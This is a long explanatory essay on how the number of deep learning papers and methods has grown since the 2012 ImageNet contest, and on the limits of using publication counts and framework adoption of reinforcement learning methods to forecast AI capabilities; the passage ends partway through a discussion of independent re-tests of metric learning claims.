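# The growth of deep learning research since 2012: explanations and use in forecasting AI capabilities

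## What grew after 2012, and why forecasters care

Deep learning is machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. It underlies most of today's AI, including the language models behind chatbots. The number of deep learning papers published each year has multiplied since 2012, and some forecasters treat that growth as evidence about how capable AI systems will become. But several steps lie between a published paper and a more capable system, and each can fail.

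A neural network is a chain of simple calculations. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by a table of adjustable numbers (the weights, or parameters), applies a simple non-linear function and passes the result to the next layer. Chawla, Nakov and colleagues (2023), in *Ten years after ImageNet*, write this as fₙ₊₁ = σ(Wₙfₙ), where fₙ is a layer's output, Wₙ a table of weights and σ the non-linear function. The weights start out random, so the first outputs are useless, and training corrects the weights using examples, such as labelled photographs. For each example, a loss function scores how wrong the network's answer was. The backpropagation algorithm then calculates how that score would change with each weight, and the program shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the score.

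After enough repetitions the layers respond to useful features that nobody programmed. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) describe these in *Deep learning* as representations at several levels of abstraction, where each layer computes its representation from the one in the layer before. In the network that made the approach famous, the first layer responded to stripes at particular angles and to blobs of colour.

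### The 2012 ImageNet contest

ImageNet is a database of more than 14 million labelled photographs, and from 2010 to 2017 its organisers ran a yearly contest using part of it. Programs had to identify the object in each photograph from a list of 1,000 categories. A program had five guesses per photograph and made an error if all five were wrong. Contestants trained their programs on about 1.2 million photographs, then labelled test photographs whose correct labels the organisers kept secret.

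In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a deep network, now called AlexNet, in the ImageNet competition. It had eight layers and 60 million parameters, and training took five to six days on two graphics cards (GPUs), whose design suits the matrix multiplications in a neural network. In the official results, the team's error was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, a University of Tokyo team whose classifiers relied on hand-designed image features.

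AlexNet's error rate is sometimes given as 16.4% rather than 15.3%, and both figures are correct. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) report in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that one network alone had an error rate of 18.2%. Averaging the predictions of five similar networks reduced this to 16.4%, and adding two more that had first trained on a larger part of ImageNet reduced it to 15.3%. The 16.4% figure is better for comparison with other years because the team reached it with only the training data that every contestant received. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) give the winning scores on that basis in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, the organisers' history of the contest.

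| Year | Winning team | Error with five guesses | Approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC Labs America and partners | 28.2% | hand-designed features |
| 2011 | Xerox Research Centre Europe | 25.8% | hand-designed features |
| 2012 | University of Toronto (AlexNet) | 16.4% | deep network |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | deep network |
| 2014 | Google (GoogLeNet) | 6.7% | deep network |

The older methods made no visible progress in 2012. The runner-up's 26.2% was slightly worse than the previous year's winning score, although the list of categories had changed a little.

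Neural networks had been out of favour until then. In a prologue to a 2017 reprint of their paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that the leading computer vision conference had rejected a paper by Yann LeCun and his collaborators on the grounds that a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system. Within a year or two of the contest, the computer vision community had switched to neural networks, and by 2014 all the top contestants relied heavily on deep ones.

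Most accounts start in 2012 because that switch was so fast. In *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, Dotan and Milli (2019) give reasons to see the date as partly a convention. Jürgen Schmidhuber's team in Switzerland had won four computer vision contests with deep networks between May 2011 and September 2012, all before the ImageNet result, and speech recognition researchers also had promising results. Dotan and Milli attribute ImageNet's greater influence partly to its size. Its main predecessor had 20 categories and fewer than 20,000 images in 2010, while ImageNet had 1,000 categories and almost 1.5 million images. A win at that scale raised hopes that the approach would work elsewhere.

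Other markers suggest different starting years. Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2018), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*, find a shift towards application-oriented learning research from 2009. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, find no clear break at the start of the deep learning era, and their estimate of the growth rate of training compute barely changes whether they start in 2010 or 2012. In a count by Nesta, a British innovation foundation, the number of deep learning papers grows especially fast only from about 2014. An estimate of growth "since 2012" is therefore more trustworthy if it changes little when the start year moves by a couple of years.

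### Five quantities that people run together

"The growth of deep learning" can mean growth in papers, in new methods, in adopted methods, in algorithmic efficiency or in capability.

The publication count is the number of papers in a database each year that meet a rule for what belongs to the field. For example, across all the years in its data, Nesta classified 10,674 of 116,730 preprints as having some deep learning content. A stricter or looser rule would have produced a different number.

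A new method is a named algorithm, architecture, loss function or training procedure that a paper proposes as its contribution. Many papers contain no new method and instead, for example, apply an existing network to a new problem or release a dataset. One new method is GSPO (group sequence policy optimization), a reinforcement learning algorithm for language models that appeared in July 2025. The model produces answers, a scoring rule rates them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

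A new method is adopted when people other than its authors build it into widely used software or models. Pan (2026), in *From RL Papers to Framework Code*, traced methods into seven open-source frameworks that practitioners use for reinforcement learning. One framework included GSPO three days after the paper came out, and all seven include it now. This was unusual, since 43 other papers proposed a general reinforcement learning method for language models in the same month, and only two of those methods reached any of the seven frameworks.

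Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the compute (the number of arithmetic operations) that training needs to reach a fixed level of performance. If an old method needs C₁ operations and a new one needs C₂ for the same result, efficiency has risen by a factor of C₁/C₂. AlexNet provides a small example. Earlier networks commonly used the tanh function for σ, but tanh flattens out for large inputs, where the weights behind it receive almost no correction. Krizhevsky and colleagues instead used the "rectified linear unit", max(0, x), which keeps rising for all positive inputs. On a small set of images, a four-layer network with rectified linear units reached a 25% training error six times faster than an equivalent network with tanh. This was a roughly sixfold gain in efficiency for one architecture and one target, and they warn that the size of the effect varies with the architecture.

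Capability is what an AI system can do. Researchers measure it with benchmarks, by the length of the tasks a system can complete, or by the system's economic use. The fall in the winning ImageNet error from 28.2% to 6.7% in four years is a gain in capability. Capability can rise without any gain in efficiency. The Toronto team cut its error from 18.2% to 16.4% by averaging five networks instead of using one, which took about five times the compute. The team also expected that its results could improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets", which would raise capability without any new methods.

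### From research growth to a forecast

AI capabilities are difficult to forecast directly, so forecasters often look at the inputs to AI progress. In the research agenda *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2018) lists the plausible main inputs as computing power, talent, data, insight and money. Forecasters can extend a steady trend in a single input or, more ambitiously, model how AI progress depends on all the inputs together, much as an economist models a factory's output. They hope to learn roughly which strategically important abilities will arrive, when and in what order, so that governments and others can prepare.

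Insight is the hardest item on Dafoe's list to count. Papers are the obvious stand-in because they are public and dated. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) already uses them to forecast research growth. It sorts the scientific literature into clusters of related papers, calculates each AI cluster's average annual growth over the past three years, and predicts its growth over the next three. Using these predictions to forecast what AI systems can do requires something like the following chain of reasoning.

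1. Research output has grown. This would be false, or much exaggerated, if the counts rose for reasons other than more research. Authors may relabel existing work as deep learning or post preprints of work they would once have left unpublished, and a database may widen its coverage.

2. The growth reflects more useful ideas. A level number of adopted methods alongside a rising number of proposals would count against this, and Pan found something close to it. Across five quarterly groups of papers, the number proposing a general reinforcement learning method grew from 72 to 386, while the number that a framework included within 180 days stayed between 5 and 7. The evidence is not decisive. Maintainers may simply lack the time to take in more, and companies may use methods that no public framework contains. By the date of inclusion, whatever the age of the paper, the frameworks' intake did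 rise during 2025, from 3 methods in the first quarter to 10 in the fourth.

3. Useful ideas raise efficiency and capability. The premise fails if improvement comes almost entirely from more compute and data. It also fails if reported gains vanish when other people test them carefully, as many did in the re-evaluations of recommendation systems and metric learning that Pan cites.

4. The growth will continue. It may not, if the supply of researchers, money or computing power runs short, or if the incentives to publish change. Dafoe makes the general point that extending a trend in an input works only when one can do so credibly, and that a change in the underlying dynamics can take that away.

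5. Therefore capability can be forecast from the growth of research. Even if everything above holds, the conclusion needs a stable relation between the amount of research and the outcomes that matter. The ImageNet contest shows how such a relation can break. Between 2010 and 2011 the winning error fell by 2.4 percentage points. A forecaster who expected the same again would have predicted about 23.4% for 2012, and the result was 16.4%. Two years are very little to extrapolate from, but a longer record of hand-designed systems would probably not have helped much, because the jump came from a switch to a different kind of system.

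Most of these premises can be partly true. For example, the number of papers might grow eightfold while the number of useful ideas only doubles, and a forecast based on the growth in papers would then predict progress that is far too fast.

### Growth rates and doubling times

Comparing such quantities requires a common measure of speed. Suppose a quantity goes from N₀ to N in T years. Its logarithmic growth rate is

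g = ln(N / N₀) / T

where ln is the natural logarithm. The annual growth rate r, the familiar percentage increase per year, follows from r = eᵍ − 1, or the other way round, g = ln(1 + r). The doubling time, which is how long the quantity takes to double at its current rate, is

doubling time = ln 2 / g ≈ 0.693 / g.

If a field publishes 1,000 papers in one year and 8,000 six years later, its annual output has doubled three times, or once every two years. Calculating the growth rate gives the same result, since g = ln 8 / 6 ≈ 0.347 per year, which is about 41% annual growth and a doubling time of 0.693 / 0.347 ≈ 2 years.

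Logarithmic growth rates are convenient for a chain of premises because they add when the quantities multiply. For instance, the number of methods that frameworks include equals the number of proposals times the share included. In Pan's data, proposals grew over one year at g = ln(386/72) ≈ 1.68, a doubling time of about five months. Over the same year, the share that a framework included within 180 days fell from 6.9% to 1.3%, a rate of about −1.67. The two rates sum to almost zero, so the number of methods included did not grow even though proposals doubled about every five months.

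Some researchers, including Sevilla and colleagues, express growth in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year. Multiplying that figure by ln 10, about 2.303, gives g. Rounding can change the result considerably. A rate printed as 0.2 orders of magnitude per year can be anywhere between 0.15 and 0.25, which corresponds to doubling times from about 24 months down to about 14.

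## How fast the number of publications has grown

Estimates of how fast the field's literature has grown range from about 9% to about 47% a year. Output doubles in about eight years at the lowest rate and in less than two at the highest. Both estimates are based on large databases and reasonable methods, but they differ in what was counted, where, and over which years.

### The main counts

The lowest estimate comes from the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of AI by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. It gives about 102,000 AI publications in 2013 and 258,000 in 2024, so g = ln(258/102) / 11 ≈ 0.084, which is 8.8% annual growth. Output rose by only 6.3% from 2023 to 2024. The count covers English-language computer science publications in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work. An automatic classifier labels each one by comparing its title and abstract with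 a list of 15,000 computer science topics.

The number of AI papers on arXiv has grown much faster. arXiv is a free online archive where researchers post papers under subject categories, usually before peer review. *Predicting the Future of AI with AI* (Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues, 2022) counted papers in four of these categories: artificial intelligence, machine learning, neural and evolutionary computing, and statistical machine learning. The number of papers per month doubled about every 23 months, a growth rate of about 44% a year. *The Pace of Artificial Intelligence Innovations* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2020) counted papers in eight categories, including language, vision and robotics. It found roughly tenfold growth every six years, or about 47% a year, reaching 33,396 preprints in 2019.

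These two studies treat whole arXiv categories as the field. Nesta instead identified deep learning papers with a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same abstracts. By this count, the number of deep learning papers on arXiv grew almost sixfold in the five years to 2019, or 43% a year. Nesta also reports that 77% of the AI papers in its data came from the latest five years. If papers grow at a steady continuous rate g, the fraction that date from the last T years is 1 − e^(−gT). Setting this to 0.77 with T = 5 gives g ≈ 0.29, which implies that AI as a whole grew by about 34% a year in Nesta's data, more slowly than deep learning.

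For comparison, *Analyzing the State of Computer Science Research with the DBLP Discovery Dataset* (Küll, 2022) reports fewer than 10,000 computer science papers on arXiv in 2011 and 60,000 in 2021. arXiv's own *Article statistics for 2025* gives 136,823 for that year. *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields* (Singh, Barme and colleagues, 2021) found that the number of arXiv articles across all subjects doubled every six years up to 2018.

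| What the count covers | Source | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI publications in OpenAlex | Stanford HAI | 2013–2024 | 8.8% | 8.2 years |
| All subjects on arXiv | Singh and colleagues | up to 2018 | 12% | 6 years |
| Computer science on arXiv | Küll | 2011–2021 | at least 20% | at most 3.9 years |
| Computer science on arXiv | Küll; *Article statistics for 2025* | 2021–2025 | 23% | 3.4 years |
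| AI on arXiv | Nesta | latest five years of its data | 34% | 2.4 years |
| Deep learning on arXiv | Nesta | five years to 2019 | 43% | 1.9 years |
| Four machine learning categories on arXiv | Krenn and colleagues | 1992–2020 | 44% | 1.9 years |
| Eight AI categories on arXiv | Tang and colleagues | 1993–2019 | 47% | 1.8 years |

Over eleven years, growth of 8.8% a year multiplies output by 2.5, while doubling every 23 months multiplies it by about 53. This gap is easy to overlook when the rates appear in different units. Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024) write in *Position*, a paper on publishing negative results, that AI publications more than doubled between 2010 and 2021. In the next sentence they cite the 23-month doubling time without commenting on the difference.

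### Why the estimates differ

One reason is that the AI Index count includes older branches of AI alongside deep learning. In 2024 its classifier labelled about 20,600 papers as knowledge-based systems, 17,500 as evolutionary computation and 11,500 as logic and reasoning, though a paper can carry several labels. Suppose, for illustration, that 2,000 of the 102,000 AI publications in 2013 were about deep learning and that these grew by 43% a year, while the other 100,000 grew by 4%. By 2024 there would be about 102,000 deep learning papers and 154,000 others. The total of 256,000 is close to the AI Index figure, so deep learning papers could have grown by 43% a year even though the AI Index total grew much more slowly.

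However, the example does not match the data for 2024, its final year. A total's growth rate is the average of its parts' growth rates, weighted by their size, so it rises as the faster-growing part becomes a larger share. In the example, the total would have grown by about 17% in 2024. The AI Index reports 6.3%, which is below its own long-run average, so differences in breadth alone cannot explain why the counts differ.

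The periods covered may explain part of the remaining difference. Nesta's and Tang's data end in 2019, and Krenn and colleagues' data end in 2020. All three datasets end before growth slowed in the AI Index series, and growth in deep learning publications may have slowed then too.

The latest AI Index figures may also be too low, because databases take time to collect papers and complete their records. Stanford HAI warns that the split between journals, conferences and archives lags, because papers often appear on arXiv before they are formally published. The share of AI publications with no known country rose to 39.3% in 2024, which Stanford HAI attributes to changes in the coverage of OpenAlex's records. If some abstracts were also missing, the classifier would have failed to identify some AI papers.

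arXiv counts have the opposite weakness, because they rise when authors start posting papers that they would previously have published only elsewhere. The number of papers on arXiv equals the number written times the fraction posted, so the two logarithmic growth rates add. For example, if the fraction of machine learning papers on arXiv had gone from 15% to 60% over ten years, this alone would add ln 4 / 10 ≈ 0.14 a year. Underlying growth of 25% a year would then look like 44%. None of these studies measures the fraction posted, so the true size of the effect is uncertain.

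The move to arXiv probably explains only part of the growth, for two reasons. First, Küll notes that computer science has also grown strongly in DBLP and Web of Science, two databases of mostly formally published work. Second, deep learning's share of the papers in Nesta's data has increased fourfold since 2012, whereas a general move to arXiv would have raised the number of other papers too and left the share unchanged. Deep learning researchers may have moved faster than their colleagues, but the difference would have to be very large to explain a fourfold increase. Deep learning research most likely grew somewhat more slowly than 44% a year in the 2010s, but far faster than 9%.

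Deep learning research has no agreed boundary. Tang and colleagues classified papers using topic words from Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine, and counted 37,925 of their 116,813 preprints (32%) as deep learning. A rule that accepts any matching topic word can also include papers that use deep learning only in passing.

### How much of the growth is specific to deep learning

Some of the growth reflects the growth of arXiv and of science as a whole. The machine learning categories grew at a logarithmic rate of about 0.36 a year and arXiv as a whole at about 0.12. Subtracting the second rate from the first gives the growth of machine learning's share, about 0.25, or 28% a year. On these figures, about two thirds of the growth in machine learning papers on arXiv was specific to the field. This estimate is slightly too low because machine learning papers contributed to arXiv's overall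 growth. The two rates also cover periods that do not match exactly.

Computer science as a whole rose from 10% of arXiv submissions in 2011 to over a third in 2021, according to Küll, and became the largest field in the archive.

Science as a whole grew more slowly than arXiv. In Scopus, a large database of peer-reviewed work, AI publications increased almost twelvefold between 2000 and 2019, while AI's share of all publications rose from 0.82% to 3.8%. These figures imply that total scientific output grew about 2.6-fold, or roughly 5% a year. arXiv's 12% is well above this, partly because more authors adopted the archive. AI publications in Scopus grew about 14% a year, which is between the rates from the AI Index and the arXiv counts, but the period starts long before deep learning took off.

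Machine learning has spread well beyond computer science. Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski (2026), in *From inference to prediction*, searched titles and abstracts in OpenAlex for 255 machine learning terms and found 4.9 million publications between 1990 and 2025. Over that whole period these make up the following shares of each discipline's output:

| Discipline | Share of its publications that mention machine learning terms |
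|---|---|
| Computer science | 15% |
| Engineering | 6% |
| Decision sciences | 6% |
| Neuroscience | 5% |
| Medicine | 3% |

In the 1990s, machine learning's share of publications was below 2% in each of the four broad domains of science that the study compares, and it jumped around 2015. The share in medicine is 3%, but medicine publishes so much that it accounts for 15% of the machine learning publications, behind only computer science and engineering.

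These shares overstate the spread of deep learning because the search terms include linear and logistic regression, which are much older statistical methods. Logistic regression is the most common term, appearing in 11% of the publications, while "deep learning" appears in 4%. The study's 15% for computer science is not directly comparable with the AI Index's figure of 40.9%. Both use OpenAlex, but the AI Index figure is for 2024 alone, while the 15% is an average over 36 years, and the two use different rules to decide which publications to count.

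Méndez Isla and colleagues separate deep learning from this general growth by dividing the yearly growth in each term's share of machine learning publications by the yearly growth of all publications in the domain. Since about 2015, deep learning's ratio has been above 1 in all four domains (the physical, life, health and social sciences). This is strong evidence that deep learning grew faster than the surrounding literature, because the number of machine learning publications was multiplying and deep learning was taking a growing share of them.

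The ratio is less informative when it is below 1, because the method may still be growing faster than the domain. Suppose that in one year the machine learning literature grows by 15%, the whole domain grows by 5% and logistic regression's share of machine learning falls by 5%. The ratio would be 0.95/1.05 ≈ 0.9, yet the number of logistic regression papers would grow by about 9%. A ratio below 1 is therefore weak support for the study's conclusion that logistic and linear regression now grow more slowly than the average in health and social sciences. Deep learning may have added to older methods in these fields more than it replaced them.

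### Is the growth still exponential?

Estimates of publication growth vary by source. In the AI Index, growth averaged about 9% a year from 2013 to 2023 and then fell to 6.3%. The drop is weak evidence of a lasting change because it covers only one year and the records may be incomplete.

Computer science on arXiv showed no slowdown up to 2025, growing by at least 20% a year between 2011 and 2021 and by about 23% a year between 2021 and 2025. It is less clear whether this pace has continued in 2026. *Authors and titles for January 2026*, arXiv's list of computer science papers for that month, has 10,471 entries, about 9% more than the 9,602 of January 2025. Both totals include cross-lists, which are papers mainly in another subject that also appear under computer science. A single month is weak evidence of a change, and the comparison understates growth if arXiv had not yet added the last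 papers of January 2026.

A 23-month doubling time for machine learning is harder to sustain. Karl and colleagues cite a figure of more than 4,000 machine learning papers a month in 2023. Starting from 4,000 in the middle of that year, the old growth rate would give about 9,900 a month by the end of 2025. All of computer science on arXiv averaged about 12,000 a month in the last quarter of 2025. Machine learning would then make up more than 80% of computer science and, at current growth rates, would overtake the entire subject in early 2027. That is impossible, because all but a few machine learning papers, which are filed only under statistics, are also counted in computer science. Machine learning's growth must slow towards that of computer science as a whole, and it has probably started to.

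Other fields suggest how this could happen. Singh and colleagues tracked each field's yearly share of arXiv papers and fitted it with a Gumbel distribution, a curve that rises quickly to a peak and falls away more slowly:

G(t) = (1/β) e^(−(t−α)/β) e^(−e^(−(t−α)/β))

Here t is the time since the field's first paper, α is the time of the peak and β sets how spread out the rise and fall are. Taking the logarithm and differentiating gives the growth rate of the field's share:

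growth rate = (1/β)(e^((α−t)/β) − 1)

This rate falls continuously, reaches zero at the peak and then turns negative. A field that follows the curve never has a constant doubling time, so a forecaster who measures a doubling time during the rise and extends it will predict too many papers. The number of papers can still increase after the share peaks if the archive grows fast enough.

The curve fitted 66 of the 72 fields in the analysis, but this does not show that machine learning will follow it. Singh and colleagues started with 175 fields and kept only those with a single peak at least three years before their data ended, which excluded any field still rising in 2018. Their result describes how fields that had already peaked rose and declined, and gives little evidence about when, or whether, a growing field will peak.

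Individual techniques within deep learning have already gone through such a cycle. Convolutional networks, the type that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, levelled off as a share of machine learning publications and then declined after 2021, according to Méndez Isla and colleagues. Large language models and GPT have had the steepest growth since 2022. The total number of publications can therefore keep growing as new techniques replace declining ones.

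Conference attendance is a separate measure of interest in the field. In 2025 the 16 major AI conferences that Stanford HAI tracks had about 101,000 attendees. NeurIPS, the largest machine learning conference, had 26,380, compared with 11,040 at ICLR, 8,000 at ICML and 6,290 at AAAI. But attendance is a poor guide to how many papers researchers are producing, because the figures combine online and in-person participants and changes in format can distort the trend. For example, ICML's attendance jumped in 2021, probably because the conference was virtual that year.

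Figures for 2026 will be harder to interpret because arXiv has changed its rules. It tightened its endorsement policy in January 2026, and it now lists literature reviews and position papers in computer science only if a peer-reviewed venue has accepted them. These changes could lower the count even if the amount of research doesn't fall, while papers written with AI tools could raise it.

### How to read a publication count

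Several simple checks catch most of the errors that these counts invite.

1. Check which date the count uses. arXiv records when authors first posted each paper and when they last revised it. The blogger Peter Woit noticed that listings in theoretical high-energy physics had gone from 780 in December 2024 to 1,192 in December 2025, and wondered whether AI-written papers were responsible. Chang (2026), in *AI analysis on AI impact on hep-th publications*, reproduced the numbers, then realised that the search had used the most recent submission date and reran it with the original one. The economics newsletter writer paulgp warns that using the latest date creates a false surge, since every revision moves an old paper into the present. With the correct dates, economics papers on arXiv grew by 14% a year in 2022–2024 and 19% in 2024–2026. The error could be large in AI, where about a third of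 preprints in 2019 had at least two updates, according to Tang and colleagues.

2. Use one edition of one source. The 2023 AI Index, as Karl and colleagues quote it, gave almost 500,000 AI publications in 2021. The 2026 edition gives 258,000 in 2024. Anyone who joined the two series would conclude that AI research had halved, but the AI Index switched to OpenAlex in 2025. Even a single database can contain artificial jumps. Méndez Isla and colleagues advise caution about OpenAlex data for 2002, when reindexing and a backlog of conference papers from the 1990s distorted the figures.

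3. Separate yearly output from running totals. arXiv's *Monthly Submissions* page gives 2,980,812 submissions by 12 March 2026, about twice the 1.46 million papers that Singh and colleagues collected up to 2018. The archive has therefore doubled in size in a little over seven years, but yearly submissions need not have doubled. A running total would keep rising even if submissions fell every year.

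4. Compare whole years, or the same month in different years. Within 2025, computer science submissions rose from 8,432 in January to 13,732 in October and fell back to 10,905 in December. A comparison of January with October would suggest 63% growth in nine months. Comparing Januaries is safer. *Article statistics for 2020* gives 3,555 for January of that year, so growth to January 2025 averaged 19% a year.

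5. Convert unusual units back into papers per year. Tang and colleagues report that an AI preprint reached arXiv every 0.262 hours in 2019. They calculate this by averaging the gaps between successive papers, but the gaps add up to about one year, so the result is simply 8,760 hours divided by 33,396 papers. The conversion can also expose mistakes. They give one deep learning preprint every 0.87 hours, which is 1.15 an hour, but elsewhere they print 1.49 an hour. Their claim that deep learning preprints arrived over 1,064 times faster than in 1994 relies on the higher number. The 0.87-hour interval implies an increase of about 820 times.

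6. Look at the search terms. "Neural network" can refer to a network of brain cells, and in pharmacology GPT usually means glutamate pyruvate transaminase, an enzyme that doctors use as a marker of liver damage. Méndez Isla and colleagues therefore excluded the first term from neuroscience and the second from pharmacology. A count without such exclusions would credit machine learning with papers that have nothing to do with it.

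## How many new methods appear, and how many come into use

More papers lead to more capable AI only if some contain methods that work and that other people use. Such methods are harder to count than papers, because researchers disagree about what makes a method new, and often only its inventors have tested it. The evidence suggests that the number of proposed methods has grown far faster than the number adopted, but it is less clear whether the best new methods are getting better.

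### What makes a method new

Clip-higher, a technique from March 2025, is a hard case when counting new methods. The usual reinforcement learning algorithms limit how far each update can change the probability of a word. Once the ratio of a word's new probability to its old one leaves a set range, such as 0.8 to 1.2, pushing it further out doesn't improve the loss. Clip-higher raises only the upper limit, which lets unlikely words gain probability faster. It is meant to prevent entropy collapse, where a model's answers become too alike.

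Clip-higher is one extra setting in code, so anyone who counts only new algorithms as new methods would leave it out. Yet few ideas in its field have spread so widely. All seven training frameworks that Pan examined offer it, and the first added it one day after the paper appeared.

The same problem arises with optimizers, the rules that turn the corrections from backpropagation into changes to the weights. Adam was the most popular optimizer when Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig reviewed the field in *Descending through a Crowded Valley* (2020). It contains a small constant that originally served only to avoid division by zero. Researchers later began to adjust this constant for each problem, which can make Adam behave much like a different, older optimizer. Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig therefore treat Adam with one adjustable setting and Adam with four as different optimizers, although both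 use the same formula. By that standard, clip-higher is a new method, but so are many changes that nobody has named.

Papers and methods also don't match one to one. The paper that introduced clip-higher contained three other techniques that at least five of the seven frameworks now offer. Several groups published the same technique, masked importance sampling, at almost the same time, and two different methods share the name GDPO.

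### Counting names, catalogue entries and models

In *AI Marker-based Large-scale AI Literature Mining* (2020), Yao, Ye and colleagues trained a program to recognise method names in 122,446 AI papers from 2005 to 2019, then traced each name to the paper that introduced it. They found 5,118 methods that papers had explicitly cited more than once, introduced in 4,105 papers. So about one paper in thirty introduced a method that later work mentioned by name.

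Such a count misses unnamed changes and methods too recent to have collected citations. Names can also be ambiguous, as with LDA, which stands for both latent Dirichlet allocation and linear discriminant analysis. The count also gives a breakthrough the same weight as a minor variation on it. Muon, an optimizer from 2024, had at least ten named variants by mid-2026.

A catalogue compiled by experts can be more accurate, but it depends on what they notice. Schmidt and colleagues listed more than a hundred optimizers and warned that their list was incomplete. They searched arXiv titles and abstracts for each name and found that fifteen optimizers accounted for more than 96% of the mentions in 2020, so most of those listed were rarely mentioned.

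Another option is to count finished systems. The research organisation Epoch AI keeps a hand-picked list of notable models, which qualify through leading performance, historical importance or high citation rates. Stanford HAI gives these yearly totals:

| 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 29 | 49 | 55 | 37 | 68 | 50 | 78 | 91 | 119 | 98 | 95 |

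The number of notable models grew by about 11.5% a year over the decade to 2024, slightly faster than AI publications counted in the AI Index but far slower than machine learning papers on arXiv. Between 2023 and 2025 the number of notable models fell by a fifth, while the number of papers kept rising.

The recent fall in the number of notable models is weak evidence that good ideas are becoming scarcer. Epoch AI keeps adding older models to its list, and a model needs time to become historically important or highly cited. Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable models in 2025 and universities produced one, so the total depends heavily on what a few companies can afford and choose to release. Most importantly, the number of models doesn't measure the number of new methods, because one model can combine dozens of new methods and another can apply old ones with more compute.

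### From papers to training software

Counting adopted methods comes closest to measuring useful ideas. Pan's October 2026 study of reinforcement learning for language models is unusually thorough because it tracks each method from its paper into the code of seven frameworks.

Pan began with 139,135 papers that appeared in three arXiv categories between January 2025 and June 2026. Of these, 6,939 mentioned both language models and reinforcement learning in the title or abstract. Pan's labelling rules narrowed these to 1,598 papers whose main contribution was a new or modified part of the training process, intended for language models in general rather than for a single task or domain.

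A method counted as included once its code reached a framework's main branch, the official version of the software. Pan wrote a program that read each framework's list of algorithms and settings at every point in its history. The frameworks often use different names for the same thing (clip-higher is "clip_ratio_high" in one and "epsilon_high" in another), so the study matched every name to a common catalogue. This found 28 of the general methods, and a search of the code for paper citations found nine more.

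Of the 1,598 methods, 37 (2.3%) had been added to at least one framework by October 2026. Seven of them are in three or more frameworks, and only one is on by default in every run. Including four more frameworks would raise the overall rate only to 2.4%, and defining a general method more broadly would lower it only to about 2.1%.

Frameworks have had less time to include methods from the newest papers. They had included 31 of the 769 methods from 2025 but only 6 of the 829 from the first half of 2026. The quarterly comparison, in which proposals rose from 72 to 386 while inclusions stayed between 5 and 7, avoids this problem because it counts only inclusions within 180 days of each paper. A longer window would probably not change the result much, because frameworks added about 25 of the 31 included methods from 2025 within 180 days.

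To see what set the included methods apart, Pan compared those 31 with a random sample of 150 that no framework had included.

| Property of the paper | Included | Not included |
|---|---|---|
| Trained a model with at least 30 billion parameters | 41% | 10% |
| Changed a coefficient, limit, mask or weight in an existing loss | 29% | 9% |
| Added a new training stage or model | 26% | 53% |
| Had an author from industry | 90% | 64% |
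| Set out to fix an observed training failure | 84% | 70% |
| Released training code | 44% | 44% |

These associations have several possible explanations. Tests on large models may convince the people who maintain the frameworks, but teams that can afford such tests may also be better known or more skilled. Companies' favouritism towards their own methods does not fully explain the gap in model size, which remains after Pan removes every paper from a company that maintains one of the frameworks.

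The second row shows that excluding changes like clip-higher as too small would leave nearly a third of the methods that frameworks adopted out of the count.

Researchers also concentrated on topics from which frameworks adopted few methods. They proposed 554 methods for the two most crowded topics, choosing which answers to train on and assigning credit to the steps within an answer, and frameworks included 4 of them. By comparison, frameworks included 10 of the 187 methods for limiting updates, correcting for outdated data and averaging the loss. Part of this difference may come from the measurement, because users can often add methods from the first group in their own code.

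### Why a method can be useful without being included

Maintainers rejected or redirected only 12 of the 1,561 methods that were not included, so the low inclusion rate mostly doesn't reflect their judgment of the methods. Pan searched all 26,960 public discussions and code proposals in the seven projects and found no reference to 1,500 of the methods. Most seem to have been left out because nobody suggested them. Suggested methods were often left out too. Contributors submitted working code for 28 proposals that were not added, and 17 of these were still open after a median of 196 days.

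Pan also read the technical reports of 13 models with at least 100 billion parameters and freely downloadable weights. Only four reports named one of the seven frameworks, and most of the others described in-house software, which may contain methods that the frameworks lack. In six reports, the developers said they had used at least one of the 13 recent methods that three or more frameworks include.

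Judgements about a method can also change. In June 2025 a developer working on NVIDIA's framework added a correction to one part of the training loss, then withdrew it because experiments showed no gain. A year later the correction returned in a bug fix, and it now applies to every run that uses that part of the loss.

Inclusion is equally weak evidence that a method works. The median included method reached a framework 30 days after its paper, too soon for much independent testing. By comparison, scikit-learn, a long-established machine learning library, generally waits until a method is three years old and has 200 citations. Frameworks also rarely remove methods. Pan found only 4 removals among 114 additions. Even clip-higher did not suit everyone, since the developers of one large model, MiniMax-M1, tried it and left it out. The inclusion rate is therefore a better measure of how much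 attention the field can give to new methods than of how many are good.

### What happened when other people tested the claims

Independent tests check quality more directly. In many of them, the reported gains shrank or disappeared, most often because the inventors had tuned their new method much more carefully than the old one they compared it with.

Metric learning is a clear example. It trains a network to place similar images close together, for uses such as recognising faces. By 2020, papers commonly reported that new methods were more than twice as accurate as the contrastive loss, a method from 2006. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) re-tested 13 losses on three image datasets. They used the same network for every loss, searched for each loss's best settings on separate validation data, and repeated the final training ten times.

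Most of the reported progress disappeared. With four trained networks used together, the contrastive loss put a correct match first for 68.1% of bird photographs, more than any newer loss. On car photographs it scored 81.8%, compared with 85.5% for the best newer loss. Musgrave and colleagues traced part of the apparent progress to a 2016 implementation that trained the old losses on only a small fraction of the available image pairs. Later authors copied its low scores instead of running the old methods properly. Many also chose their settings using the test data, which inflates the results.

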